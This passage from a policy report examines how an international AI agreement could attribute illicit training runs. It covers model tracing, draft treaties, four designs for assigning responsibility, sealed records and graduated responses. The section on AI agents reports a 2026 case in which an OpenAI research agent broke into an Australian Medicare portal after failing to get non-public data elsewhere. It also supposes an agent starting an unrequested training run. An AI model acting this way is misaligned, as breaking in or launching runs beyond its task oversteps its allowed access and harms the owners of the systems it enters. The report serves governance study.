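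If governments licensed individual training runs, inspectors could report an unlicensed run before they knew whose it was. Each licence might list the data centre, the dates and the maximum compute, so that inspectors could compare an anonymous run with the licences. But if the agreement licensed developers and let them train wherever they liked, inspectors would have to identify the developer before they could tell whether a run was licensed.

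Whether a model violated a rule on military models would depend on its purpose, as it does for chlorine under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the training data were about weapons, a verifier might be able to infer the purpose without learning who the developer was. If the data were general, the best evidence of purpose might be that the developer was working for a defence ministry, so the verifier would have to identify the developer before it could find a violation.

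Even a flat ceiling can depend on identity if it limits each developer's yearly compute rather than the compute used for each model. Inspectors would then have to know which runs belonged to the same developer before adding up their compute.

### Tracing a model after its training

A verifier might not learn of a run until the model appears, perhaps as a commercial product or a file posted online. By then the training chips may be doing other work, so the model becomes the main evidence.

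The file contains the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Inspectors can count the weights but cannot read the number of tokens directly from them. A model with 200 billion weights would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, but only 6 × 10²⁴ on 5 trillion. Only the larger run would break a limit of 10²⁵ operations, yet the two files would be the same size. Inspectors who have only the weights may therefore be unable to tell whether a violation occurred, let alone who was responsible.

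The model's output can help to date the run. If the model can describe an event in detail, at least some of its training must have taken place after that event. This could show that training continued after a ban took effect, but someone might have added the newer information in a small, lawful update.

Investigators can use a model's weights to help trace which earlier model it was built from. If a developer trained an existing model further, the new weights will often still resemble the original's. A match identifies the earlier model, but if anyone could download that model, the match does little to identify who did the later training. For a model trained from scratch, there may be no closely related model to compare. Chemists face the same difficulty when they have no reference samples.

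A model's outputs are even weaker evidence of who trained it, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. A new model may therefore copy another's phrasing, or even output the wrong company's name when a user asks who made it.

The signed certificates that Baker and colleagues describe could provide much better evidence. If every large AI chip had a secret digital key and used it to sign a record of its work, inspectors could trace a certified model to the chips that trained it, then look up the chips' owner in a registry. Inspectors would still need the data centre's records to identify the customer. A missing certificate would mean little until nearly all chips could produce one.

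Rerunning parts of the training can also test a developer's account of how it made a model. This requires the developer's code, data and intermediate results, so it can expose a false claim of origin but cannot identify an unknown maker. Scher's list of methods includes testing the models of declared organisations for improvements that their declared work does not explain. This test also starts with a known developer and checks whether it did something forbidden.

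Possessing a model does not prove that the possessor trained it. Weights are easy to copy, so a company found using a prohibited model might have stolen, bought or downloaded it.

### When an AI agent acts without instructions

Investigators may also find that the immediate actor was an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending, and that it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

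The agency that runs Medicare learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had found it by August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and five days later the agency's staff confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. They knew who was responsible before they had confirmed the problem, because the company with the best evidence had come forward.

Naming OpenAI did not settle who should answer for the agent's conduct. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that some experts wanted the company charged. The Australian government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such an offence would focus on what a company failed to do, so prosecutors might not need to find a person who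 told the agent to break in.

An AI agent with access to a company's chips could start a training run that nobody had requested. If the run exceeded a flat compute limit, it would be a violation whatever the company had intended, and the data centre's records would identify the owner, the operator and the account. But the login records would show only that the agent had started the run. To learn whether an employee had ordered it or the agent had gone beyond its task, investigators would need the agent's instructions and a log of its actions. The company under investigation would probably hold both.

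## Ways to assign responsibility under an AI agreement

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the size of AI training runs, and no international body has the job of finding illicit ones. Governments have so far only made general commitments and held talks. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training.

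*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was a major topic when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel (*China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, Slashdot, 2026). Researchers are already working on how each country could check the other, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two could cooperate on verification.

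Britain wants a broader agreement. It will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
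- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Incident reports and independent checks could one day produce evidence of a violation, but the British announcement includes no procedure for deciding whether a government or company has broken its commitments. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting the compact ahead of a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations and a very tight timetable.

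### What the published drafts say about who decides

Campaigners and researchers have gone further than governments by drafting whole treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

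An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A technical body under it would collect declarations and coordinate monitoring. It would have divisions for tracking chips, checking how people use them, controlling research and consolidating information, but none for identifying perpetrators.

A state that suspects another of a violation would notify that state and the Council. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If that did not settle the matter, the Council could order an inspection, decide whether there had been a violation, and respond with extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware or a call for sanctions. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. It also requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions and does not bar an accused member from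 voting, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. By contrast, a party to a dispute before the International Civil Aviation Organization's Council cannot vote on it.

A government could act without waiting for the Council if it had "credible evidence" that anyone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Its "protective actions" could range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort, to be used after sanctions and similar measures unless time is short, and the Council would review them afterwards. The government would have to publish which activities and assets it was targeting, but not who was behind them. It could therefore destroy a data centre in one country without having established that a company in another country was using it.

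In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), independent verification rests with the members of the Executive Council. A related draft gives more of the decision to technical staff. Under *Article IV*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it determined that a run violated the treaty, in which case it would inform all the parties.

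### Four ways to divide the work

An agreement could assign responsibility in at least four ways:

- one body detects illicit runs and names whoever ran them;
- one body detects runs, and governments decide whom to blame;
- one body detects runs, and a second then identifies the perpetrators;
- the host state or data centre operator answers by default for any illicit run on its territory or chips, unless it reported the run.

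Nobody has tried any of these arrangements on AI. Three of them rely on investigation, and most of what follows about those three is inferred from the chemical, nuclear and aviation cases. The idea behind default responsibility comes from the literature on AI.

#### One body that detects and names

The best reason to combine the tasks is that the same records often serve both. The logs that show thousands of chips working together may be stored with the logs that show whose account was using them. An inspector with no authority to name anyone might have to leave the account logs unread, and a second inspector would have to negotiate another visit to read them. At Douma, the FFM left the question of aircraft out of its report because it pointed to a culprit, and the omission weakened its account of the attack.

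The main weakness is that a government can deny access to investigators who could assign responsibility. Syria invited inspectors who could not name who had used the weapons, but kept out those who could. A government secretly sponsoring a run would have the same reason to shut out a body that could expose it. A single body would also hold a lot of sensitive information. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that uses verification equipment.

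#### A body that detects, with attribution left to states

Governments with large intelligence agencies are often better placed than inspectors to learn who ordered a violation. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning before the OPCW published its chemical results. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would probably run their own investigations regardless of a treaty's terms. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on doing their own analysis. Their draft agreement requires the technical body to give both countries everything it collects.

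But accusations against Russia mostly persuaded governments that were already inclined to believe them, and accusations about AI might persuade even fewer. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so either government would gain commercially if an accusation halted a project in the other country. A third country without its own evidence would have good reason to discount accusations from either.

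#### Two bodies in sequence

The Syrian record suggests that inspectors who cannot name a perpetrator may still collect evidence that a later team can use. The second team can also test the first team's finding, as the IIT did at Douma. But dividing the work causes delay. The OPCW took more than nine years to name the perpetrator at Kafr Zeita, partly because one team had to finish before the other could start.

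The gain in access may also be smaller than it looks. Syria let the FFM into Douma after the JIM had closed and before states voted for what became the IIT, so no international body could then identify users of chemical weapons. Douma therefore doesn't show that a guilty government will admit inspectors when it knows that another team will use their samples to assign responsibility.

An AI agreement could shorten the delay by letting the second team secure records as soon as the first team seriously suspected a violation. But this would make the link between the teams more obvious to the inspected government, which would reduce the advantage of separating them.

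### Responsibility by default

Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help with attribution. A cloud provider should notice a forbidden run on its own chips sooner than an international verifier would, and a host government should notice one on its territory. A report from either is evidence against the party it names. If either stays silent until the verifier finds the run, its silence is evidence of complicity. They raise this only as a possibility, in a few sentences, and do not work out a scheme.

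Silence is stronger evidence of complicity when the silent party could have known about the violation. In an invented example, investigators first think there is a 20 per cent chance that a host government was complicit, and that a complicit government would stay silent 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent government would have found and reported the run 90 per cent of the time, silence raises the chance of complicity to about 70 per cent. If an innocent government would have done so only 20 per cent of the time, silence raises it to just 23 per cent. Inferring complicity from silence is therefore fair to a country that monitors its data centres closely, but unfair to one that leased land to a foreign company and has no inspectors of its own.

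A host's report against a customer does not prove that the host is innocent either, because a host that took part in a run and expected inspectors to discover it could report the customer first and present itself as the victim. An agreement could reduce this risk by giving credit only for reports made before the verifier asks its first question.

Default responsibility can also work without inferring complicity. States could agree that failing to report a run is a breach in itself. International law already treats some failures this way, such as a government's failure to take proper steps to protect an embassy. The verifier would then have to show only that the run took place and that the host had a duty to report it but did not.

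The draft by Scher and colleagues includes parts of such a rule. States must not permit runs above the limits on their territory, and a state that discovers one must report and halt it. Because the duty to report covers only what a state discovers, it could give a government a reason not to look, though the draft also obliges states to prevent dangerous AI development. For banned research, Scher and colleagues consider a case in which a company in one jurisdiction has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. They want each state to be responsible for its own part. In the earlier example of a run involving states A, B and C, this would divide responsibility among the states instead of leaving it all with the host.

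Two kinds of deception would be especially hard for default responsibility to handle. A government could rent chips in a rival's territory through a front company and start a forbidden run there to get the rival blamed, much like staging a chemical attack. A developer could also divide one run among several countries. Scher and Thiergart warn that small or medium data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, might together carry out a large run. Each host might see only a job within the limit, and none would know it had anything to report.

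### How the four designs compare

The table is a judgment based on the chemical record and the draft treaties, not a result from any test.

| Design | Speed | Risk of false accusation | Access for inspectors | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body detects and names | Fast if it can get the records | Moderate; a wrong name would also damage trust in its detections | Poor where the host government is guilty | Good if it can reach customers abroad |
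| States attribute | Depends on intelligence | High when rivals accuse each other | Probably better, since inspectors accuse nobody | Depends on how many states believe the accuser |
| Two bodies in sequence | Slowest | Lowest, if the second body retests the first finding | Possibly better for the first body | Weak if naming takes years |
| Default responsibility | Almost immediate | High if silence counts as complicity, low if the charge is only failing to report | Good where the host is innocent | Strong for hosts, indirect for customers |

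#### Speed

A chemical attack is usually over before inspectors hear of it, but a verifier may discover a training run while it is in progress. The 7,500 chips in the three-state example performed about 2.6 × 10²³ operations a day, so the run would pass a limit of 10²⁵ on day 39. If inspectors noticed it on day 30, there would not yet be a violation to attribute. By the time they had proved a violation and named the developer, the model might be finished.

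Inspectors need to know where the chips are to stop a run, but not who is using them. An order to stop can therefore come before attribution, and sometimes before a finding that a violation occurred. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, without having to identify who is responsible.

A lower limit leaves less time. The same 7,500 chips would pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than four days, before the accused state's five days to explain itself had run out. They chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten seemed too slow, and they accept that even five may be too long. Their rule that states must report large runs in advance helps more, because inspectors who find an unreported large run have already found a breach and need not wait for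 the total to pass 10²⁴.

#### False accusation

A mistaken order to stop costs money, but it need not harm anyone's reputation if the verifier issues it confidentially. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, pausing 7,500 chips for a week would waste about $2.5 million of computing. An agreement could set aside money to compensate companies when a suspicion proved wrong, but it could hardly compensate a government wrongly accused of sponsoring a secret programme.

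Each step from finding that a violation occurred to naming a culprit adds room for error. Charging a host with failing to report avoids most of those steps, so it is much more likely to be correct than accusing the host of running the project, though it is a lesser charge.

#### Access

Inspectors' access will matter most in the early years of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready. Scher and colleagues would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a Council decision. During those 24 hours, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the inspected state would help approve the inspectors, and each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The United States and China would also both have to agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its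 own territory.

Default responsibility gives an innocent host a reason to cooperate that Assad's government never had. The host starts out under suspicion, and its best defence is to open the records that could identify the customer. A guilty host would still refuse. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a breach, or presume that a host that refuses is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The IIT drew no such conclusion from the Syrian government's refusal to cooperate.

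#### Deterrence

Chemical weapons cases offer little evidence that naming perpetrators deters anyone, so claims about deterrence in AI are speculative. Stopping a training run might deter developers even without attribution, because a developer who expects to lose the model has less reason to start.

Under default responsibility, the host might be punished while the customer is not. Hosts would have a reason to check customers more carefully, demand deposits or refuse business from shell companies. They might also lose customers to countries outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues treat getting every state with large amounts of compute to participate as a separate problem, and suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in cooperative countries. Without that, default responsibility could move illicit runs elsewhere instead of preventing them.

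### What a pass-or-fail check leaves out

In the strictest version of the secure equipment that Baker and colleagues propose, a compliance test releases only a pass or a fail. A fail can mean that a run exceeded the limit, so the result may be enough to find that a violation occurred, but it reveals nothing about the customer.

Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off between clarity and secrecy. Releasing a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some training data, and terabytes could leak a whole model. Attribution would need far less than either. Identifying one account among a million customers takes about 20 bits, or less than three bytes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

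The volume of information is therefore a smaller obstacle to attribution than getting the customer's identity into the equipment, which cannot release an identity that nobody has entered. The operator would have to attach a verified identity to each job before it ran, and even then the account might belong to a reseller or shell company rather than the developer. Customers might also object, since competitors could learn a lot from how much compute each customer was buying. States could partly address this objection by programming the equipment to release the account number only after a fail.

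Someone could rig a test so that even 20 bits carried something else, such as part of a password, and thousands of tests could together leak a lot. Both sides would therefore have to inspect the program in advance and limit how often it ran.

### Records to seal at detection and open later

States could also preserve evidence for attribution without letting anyone read it immediately. When the verifier detected a suspicious run, the operator would have to stop deleting records and seal copies of them. The table lists records that investigators would probably want, based on the earlier example.

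| Record | Later question it could help to answer |
|---|---|
| Account, billing and payment records | Who paid? |
| Login records and messages | Who directed the run, and from where? |
| Network recordings and snapshots of chip memory | How large was the run, and did the chips work together? |
| Training code, data and saved copies of the model | What was the developer making? |
| Instructions to AI agents and logs of their actions | Did a person order the run? |

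Verification proposals already include some of the technology for this. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure processors that could sit beside AI chips and save snapshots of the chips' memory. Baker and colleagues would use cryptographic hashes to check that a company's statements in one place match its statements in another. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file in any way almost certainly changes the code. If the verifier hashed the records on the day of detection, it could later tell whether anyone had altered them, even if it had never read them.

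Because a hash cannot stop a company from destroying the file, the verifier would also need an encrypted copy stored where no single party controlled it, with the key divided so that neither the host state nor the verifier could open it alone. The OPCW does something similar when it divides chemical samples among the inspected state and independent laboratories. The operator would have to hand over the copy promptly, to avoid a delay like the one before the FFM sealed the Douma cylinders.

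Rules that protect privacy could destroy evidence before it can be used to assign responsibility. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for only a short time, perhaps days, especially when checks find no discrepancy. They also suggest letting large customers store their own data, which would leave the evidence with a possible suspect. An agreement could keep both rules for ordinary use and suspend them automatically when a check finds a discrepancy. Cost should not prevent this, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data people send to a large model for a month adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it.

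States would have to agree in advance on who could open the seal. If the host state could refuse, a guilty government would. If the verifier could open it at will, companies would hesitate to put anything valuable inside. One compromise would be to open billing and login records automatically after a finding that a violation occurred, but keep code and models sealed unless investigators showed that they needed them. The related draft treaty similarly keeps declared runs secret until its agency determines that there was a violation. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, which withholds nothing from Washington and Beijing, a company in a third country would have much less protection.

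Sealed records may also become more useful over time, as some of the Kafr Zeita evidence did. A login record that is useless today might identify a developer once a whistleblower comes forward or investigators trace a shell company's owners.

### Responding to an ambiguous finding

A verifier will often have evidence that looks suspicious but may have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly forceful responses to such evidence. These can be applied to the data centre discussed earlier, whose declarations were missing 18 million chip-hours.

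The verifier would begin by asking the operator for an explanation. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal with such questions promptly. The operator might show that it had forgotten to declare several small jobs. A neutral party should judge the answer, which did not happen in the exchange of questions over Navalny's poisoning.

If the explanation was unconvincing, the verifier could test more chips and interview more staff at the suspicious site. Nuclear inspectors similarly recount all the material at a facility, and the disruption also gives operators a reason to keep accurate records. After that, the verifier could ask for tests that release more information, or for more people to examine the declarations directly. Baker and colleagues would start with the company's own employees and let the verifier read code only if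 necessary.

In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. As with an order to stop a single run, the verifier would need to know where the chips were, but not who was responsible. The shutdown would also give the operator a strong reason to find the missing customer quickly.

Only the last of these responses, a partial penalty, requires a decision about who should bear it. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties because a cheat might otherwise arrange a series of small incidents, each too ambiguous to punish. Suppose a data centre has five incidents, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being a real violation. The chance that at least one was real is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, even though each incident on its own was probably not a violation.

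If five different customers were involved, that calculation would justify acting against the data centre but not against any individual customer. Penalising the operator would be fair if it had failed to keep proper records or report what it saw. Before a customer could be penalised, investigators would still have to work out which incident was real and whose run it was.
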